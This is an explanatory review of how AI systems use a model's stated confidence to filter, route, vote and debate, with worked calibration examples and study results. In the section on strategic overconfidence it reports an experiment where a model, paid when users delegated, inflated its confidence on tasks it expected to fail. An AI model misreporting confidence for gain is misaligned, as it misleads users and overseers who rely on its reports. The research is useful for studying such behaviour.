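# Risks of weighting AI outputs by the model's own stated confidence

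## What confidence-based schemes do and what they need from the number

A language model can state, as a number or phrase, how likely its answer is to be right. Many AI systems use this stated confidence to decide what to do next. If confidence is low, the system may hold the answer back or send the question to a more expensive model. If it is high, the system may give the answer more weight than competing ones. This can reduce errors and costs. The risks are that inaccurate confidence leads the system to trust wrong answers, and that a model gains influence by overstating its confidence.

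Suppose we ask three models when the Suez Canal opened. Model P answers 1869 with 55% confidence, model Q answers 1869 with 35%, and model R answers 1859 with 95%. The canal opened in 1869, but digging began in 1859, so R's mistake is easy to make. A system could use these numbers in four ways.

Under selective prediction, a system answers only when the confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. With the threshold at 80%, a system that runs on P or Q alone abstains, and one that runs on R returns the wrong year.

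The system could pass the question to another model. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first and a stronger one takes over when the cheap model's confidence is low. If P is the cheap model, its 55% confidence triggers the handover. If R is the cheap model, there is no handover and nobody checks its answer of 1859. Some systems skip the first attempt. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) trains models to choose between solving and delegating before they write any answer.

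It could weight a vote. A plain majority gives 1869, two to one. A confidence-weighted vote adds up the confidences behind each answer, giving 0.90 for 1869 and 0.95 for 1859, so the one confident error wins. The result depends on the details of the weighting. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) includes a variant that adds the square roots of the confidences, which would make 1869 win by 1.33 to 0.97. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an answer 3 points for "very confident", 2 for "moderately confident" and 1 for "uncertain". If R, P and Q chose those phrases in that order, the vote would tie. A more cautious rule, in *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026), accepts any answer that two models share and uses confidence only when all three differ.

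Finally, a scheme could show the confidence scores to the participants in a debate or to its judge. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025), models read each other's reasons, answers and confidence scores and then respond again. At the end, the system takes the most confident model's answer. If no model changed its opening position, R would win here too.

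Confidence comes in two main forms. Stated (or verbalized) confidence is what the model writes when asked for it, such as "80%" or a phrase from a fixed list. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, "almost certain" stands for 0.9 to 1.0. Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens (small pieces of text) in its answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the usual method, which is to multiply the probabilities of all T tokens and take the T-th root, so that answers of different lengths are comparable. A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a sequence probability of 0.36 and a length-normalized confidence of 0.6. As *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out, a token score need not be a probability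 of correctness, so 0.6 doesn't necessarily mean the answer has a 60% chance of being right.

### Two models that are each right 70 times in 100

Researchers use several measures to judge a confidence signal, and these can give opposite results. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A reports 70% confidence every time. Model B reports 99% on every right answer and 90% on every wrong one.

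Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. A is perfectly calibrated, while B is badly calibrated because the answers it gives with 90% confidence are never right.

Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, when the difference is positive. B's mean confidence is 0.963, so its overconfidence is 0.263, and A's is zero. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found average confidence of 88% and average accuracy of 79% across eleven models. Averages like these can hide errors that cancel out, because a model may report too much confidence on hard questions and too little on easy ones.

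Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids some of that cancelling. It sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps according to how many answers each bin holds:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|, summed over the bins b

Here n_b is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total number of answers. All of A's answers fall in one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.70, so its ECE is 0. B has 70 answers with a gap of 0.01 and 30 with a gap of 0.90, so its ECE is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.277, or about 0.28. The result depends on where the bins begin and end. For example, Michael and colleagues plot their results in bins that would put 0.90 and 0.99 together, which would make B's ECE 0.26.

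Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins. B's answers form 70 × 30 = 2,100 such pairs and the bet wins on all of them, so B's AUROC is 1. Every pair from A is a tie, which counts as half a win, so A scores 0.5, the same as a coin flip. Only the order of the confidence values matters, so B's AUROC would still be 1 if it reported 59% and 50% instead of 99% and 90%.

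The Brier score is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), averaged over all answers, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

A's Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. B's is 0.243, nearly all of it from the 30 wrong answers, which each have a squared error of 0.81. A therefore ranks above B, even though a user can't tell from A's confidence which answers to trust.

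A standard decomposition of the Brier score shows why. The score equals reliability (the calibration error) minus resolution (how far accuracy differs between confidence levels) plus uncertainty (how mixed the outcomes are to begin with). Uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both models. A has zero reliability error and zero resolution. B has a reliability error of 0.243 and a resolution of 0.21, the maximum possible here. B's error is easy to correct through recalibration. Anyone with a set of known answers can learn to read B's 99% as 100% and its 90% as 0%, which reduces its Brier score to zero. Recalibration can't improve A, because A gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence.

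The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by reporting its real probability. A model whose real estimate is 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.29 if it reports 99%. Many sensible-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between report and outcome, the same model would do best by reporting 100%. ECE lacks the property too. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can push ECE toward zero by predicting its overall accuracy every time, as A does.

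Real signals show a milder version of the same split. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers, on 842 questions with small Qwen2.5 models. Stated confidence had about half the ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but sampling agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence got its low ECE much as A does, by staying close to the average accuracy of 28%. Training can push a model the same way. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), training a model with a Brier-based reward lowered its ECE but did not improve its AUROC.

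### What each use requires

With a threshold of 95%, B returns its 70 right answers and withholds the 30 wrong ones, giving a coverage (share of questions answered) of 70% and a selective risk (error rate among those answered) of zero. A returns nothing at that threshold and everything, errors included, at 70%. A threshold tuned on known answers therefore needs discrimination but not calibration. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applies this in a training method that uses only the rank of each confidence score, so any score that ranks answers will work.

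The tuning is essential, though. An operator who set the threshold at 90% because a 10% error rate sounded acceptable would accept all of B's answers and get an error rate of 30%. It also helps if the number takes many values. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) found that even frontier-class models produced only 2 to 13 distinct levels at which to set a threshold.

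Discrimination still helps a lot when the signal is less perfect than B's. In a 100-item test in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a confidence score built from simple signs, such as how many sampled answers agreed, had an AUROC of 0.833. Overall, 62 answers were right, including 47 of the 50 most confident. The order was poor further down, where the next 25 answers contained 6 right ones and the bottom 25 contained 9. AUROC is an average over all pairs of right and wrong answers, so a good value doesn't guarantee that the ranking holds around the particular threshold an operator picks.

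Passing questions on has the same requirement, and getting the overall rate right is not enough. One of the models that Yang and colleagues trained chose to solve 82.4% of math questions itself, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But it often picked the wrong questions, and only 79.0% of its decisions were correct, fewer than if it had attempted every question.

Comparing or adding up numbers from different models also requires a common scale. Suppose a system asks both A and B and returns the more confident answer. B's lowest number is 90% and A's only number is 70%, so the system always returns B's answer and gets 70 questions right. But B is wrong on all 30 questions where it reports 90%, and if A's correct answers are spread evenly, A is right on 21 of them. Recalibrating B first would raise the total to 91. A weighted vote between models has the same weakness, as does a debate that ends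 with the most confident speaker's answer. This is a good reason to recalibrate the scores before the debaters see them, as Lin and Hooi do. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing an author's age, and in five of them stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or inversely related to it. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so the number mostly indicated which model had produced it.

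When the votes are repeated samples from one model, the scale matters less, but the confidence has to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. It assigns 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. Its calibration is perfect and, with equal numbers of each kind, its AUROC is 0.95. But in a vote on any single question, all the weights are equal, so the confidence changes nothing. The paper's experiments support this. Of four ways to extract confidence, the one with the lowest ECE helped the weighted vote least.

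Schemes that use the number as a probability are the ones that need it to be calibrated. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can do a task herself at cost e, or pay an AI agent a smaller fee c and risk failure. If success is worth r, she should delegate when the agent's chance of success is above 1 − (e − c)/r. With r = 10, e = 5 and c = 1, that threshold is 60%. If she takes B's numbers at face value, she delegates everything and nets an average of 6 per task. If B's numbers are recalibrated, she delegates the 70 tasks that will succeed, does the other 30 herself and nets an average of 7.8.

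### Mistaken and strategic overconfidence

A model's stated confidence can be too high for two reasons. The model may overestimate its chance of being correct, or it may report a number higher than its best estimate because doing so brings some benefit, which is strategic overconfidence. ECE and the other measures don't distinguish these cases, because they compare only the reported confidence with the outcome.

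A gap between report and estimate also doesn't always involve strategy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that stated confidence depends both on whether the model internally registers its uncertainty and on whether it puts that uncertainty into words accurately. Sarfati and colleagues trained small classifiers on a forecasting model's internal activations to predict correctness, and the classifiers had a much lower ECE than the model's stated confidence. This suggests that the model carries information its reports leave out. It isn't evidence of concealment, because the classifiers had learned from known outcomes.

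To distinguish strategic misreporting from mistaken self-knowledge, a researcher has to know the model's own estimate of its chance of success. Arghal and colleagues supplied that estimate by telling a language model its true probability of success on each task. The model played an agent that earns a fee whenever the user delegates, and it could report either high or low confidence. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and almost never reported low confidence on tasks it had been told it would probably complete. Mistaken self-knowledge can't explain this, but the result comes from one model in a game with an explicit payoff, and it is weak evidence of how often deployed models face such a payoff.

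Another test used real multiple-choice math questions, where the model had to estimate its own chances of being right, and compared the confidence it reported in the game with the confidence it reported when asked directly. The model was overconfident by 0.096 when asked directly and by 0.192 in the game, so about half of its overconfidence in the game came from the incentive.

The distinction matters most for recalibration, which works only while a given confidence level corresponds to the same accuracy. Suppose B gained something from every answer that passed the 95% threshold and began to report 99% on all its answers. Its AUROC would drop from 1 to 0.5, and no mapping could recover which answers were doubtful. The model in the experiment showed a partial version of this effect. Between direct questioning and the game, the difference between its mean confidence on right and wrong answers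 fell from 0.285 to 0.139, and its accuracy on answers reported at 90% or more fell from 86.8% to 74.0%. A correction fitted to the direct answers would have overstated the model's accuracy once the incentive appeared.

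## Where the confidence number comes from and what it measures

An operator can ask the model for its answer and a percentage in the same prompt, or ask for the percentage in a separate call that shows the model the question and its finished answer. If the model replies with a phrase, the operator has to turn it into a number. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", and assigns them evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. On a scale of 0 to 100, the stated confidence of GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick clusters on round numbers, and *Rescaling confidence* (2026) shows that this pattern changes on other scales, such as 0 to 20 or 60 to 100.

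An operator with access to token probabilities can skip the question. On a multiple-choice test the model gives a probability to each option, and its confidence is the probability of the option it chose. These probabilities are often too extreme, so researchers apply temperature scaling. They divide the logarithms of the probabilities, ℓ, by a constant T that they fit on questions with known answers:

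confidence = softmax(ℓ / T), read at the chosen option

The softmax function turns the results back into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the four options have probabilities of 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. With T = 2, the confidence in the first option drops from 0.80 to 0.54.

Reading confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to its answer options works less well for models that reason before answering, because they have often put nearly all the probability on one option by the time they write the final answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, avoided this problem on two benchmarks by cutting off the reasoning 95% of the way through, asking for the current answer and reading the probabilities at that point.

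In a method known as P(True), the operator shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability of the token "true". An operator without access to token probabilities can only ask the model to write its estimate of P(True) as a number, and that number is another form of stated confidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) used this version in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*.

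In the last common method, the operator puts the same question to the model several more times and counts how many of the new answers match the original. The model isn't asked to judge anything. With three extra samples, the score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. For free-text answers, someone also has to decide what counts as a match. The method fails when a model repeats the same mistake. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, all three extra samples matched the original answer on four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

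One hybrid method, from *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), weights the digits of a stated confidence by their token probabilities. For example, if a model has a 60% chance of writing "90", a 30% chance of "80" and a 10% chance of "70", the weighted confidence is 85%. This gives a finer scale. Averaged over all possible cutoffs, the accuracy of the answers kept was 2.3 points higher than with plain stated confidence.

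| Method | Extra cost per question | Possible if the provider hides token probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage or phrase, given with the answer | A few tokens | Yes |
| Percentage or phrase, in a separate call | One short call | Yes |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | None, or one call for some reasoning models | No |
| P(True) | One short call | Only as a written estimate |
| Agreement among samples | One full answer per sample | Yes |
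| Stated number weighted by token probabilities | None beyond asking | No |

Token probabilities can be missing even for models with downloadable weights. Kumaran had no option probabilities for Kimi K2 Think or GPT-OSS-120B, for example.

Early studies disagreed about which of these methods was best. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) and found that token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained to follow instructions. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that stated confidence was too high and that agreement among samples was more reliable.

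Later work suggests that no method is best in every case. Meyer and colleagues found the opposite of the 2024 result. Confidence stated with the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Sonnet 5, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among three samples. These figures are rough because there were only 99 questions and few errors. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed that asking a model for its confidence doesn't undo the damage that instruction training does to calibration. Across six open models, the instruction-trained versions were worse calibrated than the originals whether the confidence came from P(True), a percentage or a phrase.

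### Correctness or readiness to commit

All these methods assume that the number is related to whether the answer is correct. Kumaran tested this assumption for stated confidence by comparing the confidence a model states with what the model does later.

In the first of the experiment's two phases, the model answers a question. In a separate call, it then sees the question and its answer and is asked for its confidence, either as one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100. In the second phase, the model sees the question and its answer again and must decide whether to commit or abstain. A fictitious user gets the answer if the model commits and "I don't know" if it abstains. Nothing in the first phase mentions this decision.

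Each confidence signal therefore has two AUROCs on the same set of questions. One shows how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, and the other how well it separates the answers the model commits to from those it withholds. Kumaran calls the difference the decision-truth gap:

gap = AUROC(abstention) − AUROC(correctness)

A signal that scores 0.75 on abstention and 0.60 on correctness has a gap of 0.15.

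Kumaran first tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, all answering without reasoning. Each model answered 2,000 factual questions with four options and 500 harder science questions with ten. Across the eight combinations of model and dataset, temperature-scaled token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence did worse, at 0.53 to 0.65 when given as phrases and 0.51 to 0.68 when given as numbers.

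Stated confidence predicted the model's decision to abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. For confidence stated in phrases, this gap was positive in all eight combinations, ranging from 0.05 to 0.26 with a median of 0.13. For confidence stated in numbers, it ranged from −0.05 to 0.25. Token probability predicted abstention and correctness about equally well, with a gap ranging from −0.06 to 0.14 and a median of 0.02. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, an earlier study by Kumaran and others, found a similar pattern. Stated confidence helped predict abstention even after accounting for token probability, although it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

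There is a simpler explanation for such a gap. Suppose stated confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness and nothing else, and the model abstains whenever the estimate is below 60%. Stated confidence would then predict abstention perfectly, because it alone determines the decision. It would predict correctness less well, because some answers with 80% confidence would be wrong and some with 40% would be right, so the gap would be large. Kumaran compares this account with one in which stated confidence is the sum of a truth signal and a separate inclination to commit.

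To tell them apart, Kumaran used token probability as a stand-in for the truth signal. He fitted a line that predicts stated confidence from token probability and kept the residual, the difference between the stated confidence and the line's prediction. If the line predicts 70% and the stated confidence is 90%, the residual is +20 points. Kumaran argues that if the simple account is right, this residual is measurement noise and should predict neither correctness nor abstention.

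The residual from the phrase scale predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64. For correctness, its median was 0.49, no better than chance, and in some cases it was as low as 0.40. In the reverse test, Kumaran removed from token probability whatever it shared with stated confidence, and the remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). The result for stated confidence also held after he controlled for question difficulty and whether the answer was right. The original prompt for the second phase included a warning to be cautious, but a neutral version without it gave similar gaps.

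Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer more than the chance that the answer is correct. The residual test is good evidence that stated confidence added little information about correctness beyond token probability in these models, but it is weaker evidence about what the residual measures. If a model overrates an answer because it sounds plausible, that mistake could both raise its stated confidence and make it commit. The mistake would then predict the decision without predicting correctness, just as the residual does. The confidence rating and the decision also both come from prompts that show the model its finished answer, whereas token probability is measured as the model answers.

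Under either reading, an operator who filters by stated confidence will partly reproduce the model's own tendency to answer, including when it is wrong. The number still contains some information. In every combination Kumaran tested, models abstained more often when their answer was wrong.

The gap also appeared in four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode, Kimi K2 Think and GPT-OSS-120B. It was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median of 0.16. But token probability was a weaker alternative to stated confidence in these models, predicting correctness less well in four of the seven combinations where it was available. This makes the residual test less conclusive for reasoning models, because the test depends on token probability being a good measure of the evidence for an answer.

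### How the number forms inside the model

A model could work out its confidence only when someone asks, or it could form an assessment while answering and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They took the model's internal activations at the line break after a low-confidence answer and inserted them at the same point after a high-confidence answer. The model's stated confidence in the second answer fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had much less effect, so the disruption itself doesn't explain the change. Since the line break comes before the request for a rating, the model must have formed some assessment by then.

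The stored assessment also explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. Kumaran and colleagues took this as a sign that the model evaluates the answer's quality in a richer way. Kumaran's later work makes that reading less likely, or at least suggests that the evaluation isn't mainly about correctness. In Gemma 4, a simple classifier trained on the activations right after the answer predicted whether the model would later commit to the answer or abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while a similar classifier for correctness reached 0.66. Kumaran then shifted the activations along a direction linked to stated confidence but not to token probability. Shifting them toward low confidence made the model abstain more often, which suggests that this internal state helps cause the decision.

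The stated number is usually too high. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced the inflation to a small set of components in two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence, replaced the wrong answer in the conversation with the correct one, and measured how this changed the model's tendency to write a high number (70 or more) rather than a low one (30 or less). For the cases where this tendency dropped sharply, they identified which components contributed most to the difference.

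Fewer than 0.6% of the connections between components were enough to reproduce about 70% or more of the preference for high numbers. Removing those connections eliminated 74 to 79% of it. The important components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and were largely the same across three question sets.

Zhao and colleagues then intervened on the ten most important components while the model was stating its confidence. One method replaced the components' activity with an average from the runs with substituted answers. The other, called steering, subtracted part of the difference between the two kinds of run. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, replacement reduced Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.018, and steering reduced Qwen's from 0.492 to 0.111. The effects were smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, where ECE fell at best from 0.171 to 0.074 for Llama and from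 0.281 to 0.188 for Qwen.

These gains are in calibration. The study measured ECE and the Brier score but not AUROC, and simply lowering every confidence number would improve both measures for a model this overconfident. Platt scaling, an ordinary recalibration method that fits a simple curve to answers already marked right or wrong, gave a lower ECE than either intervention in all four comparisons. The work is therefore useful mostly for what it shows about the mechanism.

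In a control experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen's wrong answers with other plausible wrong answers, or with unrelated words of similar length. The preference for high numbers fell about as much as it did when they substituted the true answer. These components therefore raise confidence in the model's original answer whether or not it is true, and don't detect errors.

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, found that a model's numerical confidence ratings can reflect uncertainty less well than its words. They gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles, such as one where a pencil is in one of three boxes and the story rules out only one of them, and asked whether the pencil was in a particular box. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of such cases when it completed a sentence and could write "might", 27% when it could answer "I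 don't know", and 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

The same study identified 20 internal features that push the model toward uncertain wording. Without them, the model defaulted to writing as if it were certain. Strengthening them corrected 32 of 34 overconfident sentences and turned 30 of 82 unjustified answers into "I don't know". But it corrected only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings, because the model already gave a rating of 5 a probability of about 95%. The study tested only one small model with its reasoning switched off, but it shows that a model can represent uncertainty that barely affects the number it reports.

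### When the number moves but the answer doesn't

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options of each MMLU question as an answer, once in the model's own turn and once in the user's, and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. Averaged over six open models, confidence was higher for answers in the model's own turn by 15.8 percentage points when measured with P(True), 18.1 when the model gave its confidence as a percentage and 26.8 when it gave it as a phrase.

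The size of this "ownership bias" varies a lot. For percentages it was 35 points in Qwen3 30B and under 2 in Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5.2 showed it too, at 8 to 22 points depending on the method. The direction of the bias may be surprising, since models tend to agree with users. The paper suggests that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for that answer. The prompts also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" in one, "the answer" in the other), so the position in the conversation may not account for the whole effect.

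A simple correction for this bias is to present the model's answer as if the user had written it and then ask for a rating. On MMLU, this lowered ECE by an average of 0.10 with P(True), 0.18 with percentages and 0.26 with phrases. The ratings were still incoherent, however. Only one of the four options is right, so the confidences should add up to 100%, but they added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the model's turn and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's.

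Models still somewhat favour their own answers when the prompt doesn't say who gave them. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* had five open models rate answers that the researchers supplied. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. The models were also poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones. A correct answer got only 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong one, and in 46% of pairs the two got the same rating. The gap was larger between two correct answers that were written differently. On trivia questions with several accepted answers, the standard form got 11.4 points more than an equally correct alternative. A related failure is that the stated number often doesn't depend on the answer the model gave, which *ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2025) identifies as a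 main cause of overconfidence.

Wording has a smaller effect, but it can change decisions. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for confidence again with two equivalent prompts. One asked for the probability of being correct on a scale of 0 to 100, and the other asked for the probability of being wrong, which they subtracted from one. Scores moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. A system with that threshold would have returned or withheld those answers depending only on the wording. Neither wording was consistently better. The first prompt improved AUROC for DeepSeek Flash but reduced it for Sonnet 5.

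A model's stated confidence can vary even when it is asked the same question repeatedly. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), the standard deviation of a Claude model's ratings of the same question averaged 2 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 13 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Larger models' ratings seem to vary less across different wordings, according to *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026).

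Token probabilities can be read without asking the model for a rating, but they depend on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* measured the token probability of identical answers in two settings, first with only the question in the prompt and then with the full prompt that had produced the answer, including a request for a guess and a probability. Average token confidence was 0.149 in the first setting and 0.732 in the second. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the ranking of the answers changed as well as the level of confidence. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, which was better than token probability in the first setting and worse in the second. This may be one reason the early comparisons disagreed. Most of the change between settings came from the instructions in the prompt. A threshold chosen under one prompt can therefore be badly wrong under another,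 even if the model and its answers stay the same.

Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, looked for phrases in models' reasoning that went with high or low token confidence in the final answer. Phrases such as "answer wait let" went with higher confidence, although they sound like hesitation. When the researchers told seven models to avoid the five phrases most associated with high confidence, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in six. But telling the models to use those phrases also lowered ECE in five. Both instructions changed accuracy too, in one case from 27% to 50%. The instructions evidently changed how the models reasoned, so the experiment doesn't show that the phrases themselves raise confidence.

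## How closely confidence tracks accuracy

Stated confidence can still be useful if it shifts with the wording of a prompt, as long as it rises and falls with accuracy. How well it does so depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Michael and colleagues found average confidence of 88% and average accuracy of 79%, but the models were overconfident on some kinds of question and underconfident on others. They preregistered the study, committing to the main analyses in advance, and gave six sets of questions to eleven models from 2024 and 2025. On multiple-choice questions, each model gave a probability for every option, and its confidence was the highest of these.

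Models were overconfident on logic problems from the US law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, and on HaluEval, where they had to judge ready-made answers, about half of them false. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident. The 9-point average therefore depends partly on the mix of questions, and a test with more science trivia would have produced a smaller figure. The logic result is also less certain than the others because the researchers kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable format, which left 86 of the original 230.

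### Difficulty with known probabilities

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the form of the question the same. Comparing other question sets doesn't isolate difficulty, because a logic problem and a reading passage differ in many other ways. Each LifeEval prompt gives a person's sex and a minimum age they reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A narrower margin makes the question harder.

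The true probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For a guess k and a margin r, it is

p = Σ S_i × q_i, summed over the ages i from k − r to k + r

S_i is the chance that someone of that sex who has reached the minimum age lives to age i, and q_i is the chance that a person who reaches age i dies at that age. If half of a group lives to 84 and 8% of those people die at 84, that age adds 4 percentage points to the sum. With a margin of one year, the sum covers only three ages, so even the best guess usually has a low chance of success. The researchers can calculate this chance for any guess, so their measure of difficulty doesn't depend on which questions the models missed.

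With the one-year margin, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of being right. With the 20-year margin, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, and the chance of being right was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s.

Reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. Almost all of the difference was in the confidence, since the reasoning models' guesses were hardly better. Those guesses had an average chance of success of 54.2%, compared with 52.8% for the chat models and 56.8% for the best possible guesses.

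| Model | Type | Average chance of success | Mean confidence | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.327 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.604 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.874 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 0.996 |

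The slope in the last column shows how fast overconfidence grows as questions get harder. It is near 0 if confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and near 1 if confidence doesn't change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 was about as confident with a one-year margin as with a 20-year one.

The comparison doesn't show that reasoning itself improves calibration, because the chat group included older and smaller models. The life tables may also have been in the models' training data. A reasoning model that can reproduce them can calculate the probability, which it can't do for most questions people ask.

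### Why noise produces the hard-easy effect

The hard-easy effect appears whenever confidence is a noisy measure of the chance of success, even without any tendency to exaggerate. Michael and colleagues consider this the simplest explanation. Suppose half the questions in a test are hard and half are easy, and a model gets 20% of the hard ones and 80% of the easy ones right. The model has an internal signal for whether a question is hard or easy, but the signal is wrong a quarter of the time.

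Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and a model answers 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones correctly. The model judges a question's difficulty correctly three times out of four. When a question looks easy, its chance of being right is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%, so the best confidence to report is 65%. When a question looks hard, the best report is 35%. If the model reports these figures, its confidence averages 42.5% on the hard questions and 57.5% on the easy ones. It is 22.5 points overconfident on hard questions and 22.5 points underconfident on easy ones. Yet it is perfectly calibrated over the whole test, because answers with 65% confidence are right 65% of the time and answers with 35% confidence are right 35% of the time.

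This is a problem for anyone who relies on recalibration. An operator could confirm on the full test that answers given with 65% confidence are right 65% of the time. If users then sent only hard questions, answers with that confidence would be right 20% of the time.

Noise doesn't explain everything, though. The two errors in the example cancel out, so noise of this kind can't make a model overconfident on average. That fits the reasoning models on LifeEval, whose mean confidence of 53.5% was close to their average chance of success. But the chat models averaged 66.5%, nearly 14 points too high, even though the question states the margin and so gave them the information to lower their confidence. Michael and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may also arise because a model lacks relevant knowledge without any sign that it is missing, or because training on human preferences rewards confident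 answers if people like them.

### Small models on hard questions

Small models can be much more overconfident than these averages suggest. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five instruction-trained open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options. The models answered between 16% and 29% of questions correctly, and their mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal between 0 and 1 didn't remove the overconfidence in any of the models.

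The models' token probabilities on the same questions were 25 to 60 points lower than their stated confidence. In Llama 3.2 3B, token-probability confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.085, compared with 0.625 for stated confidence, so the model had a fairly well calibrated signal that its stated confidence didn't reflect. In Gemma 3 4B, however, even token-probability confidence had an ECE of 0.497.

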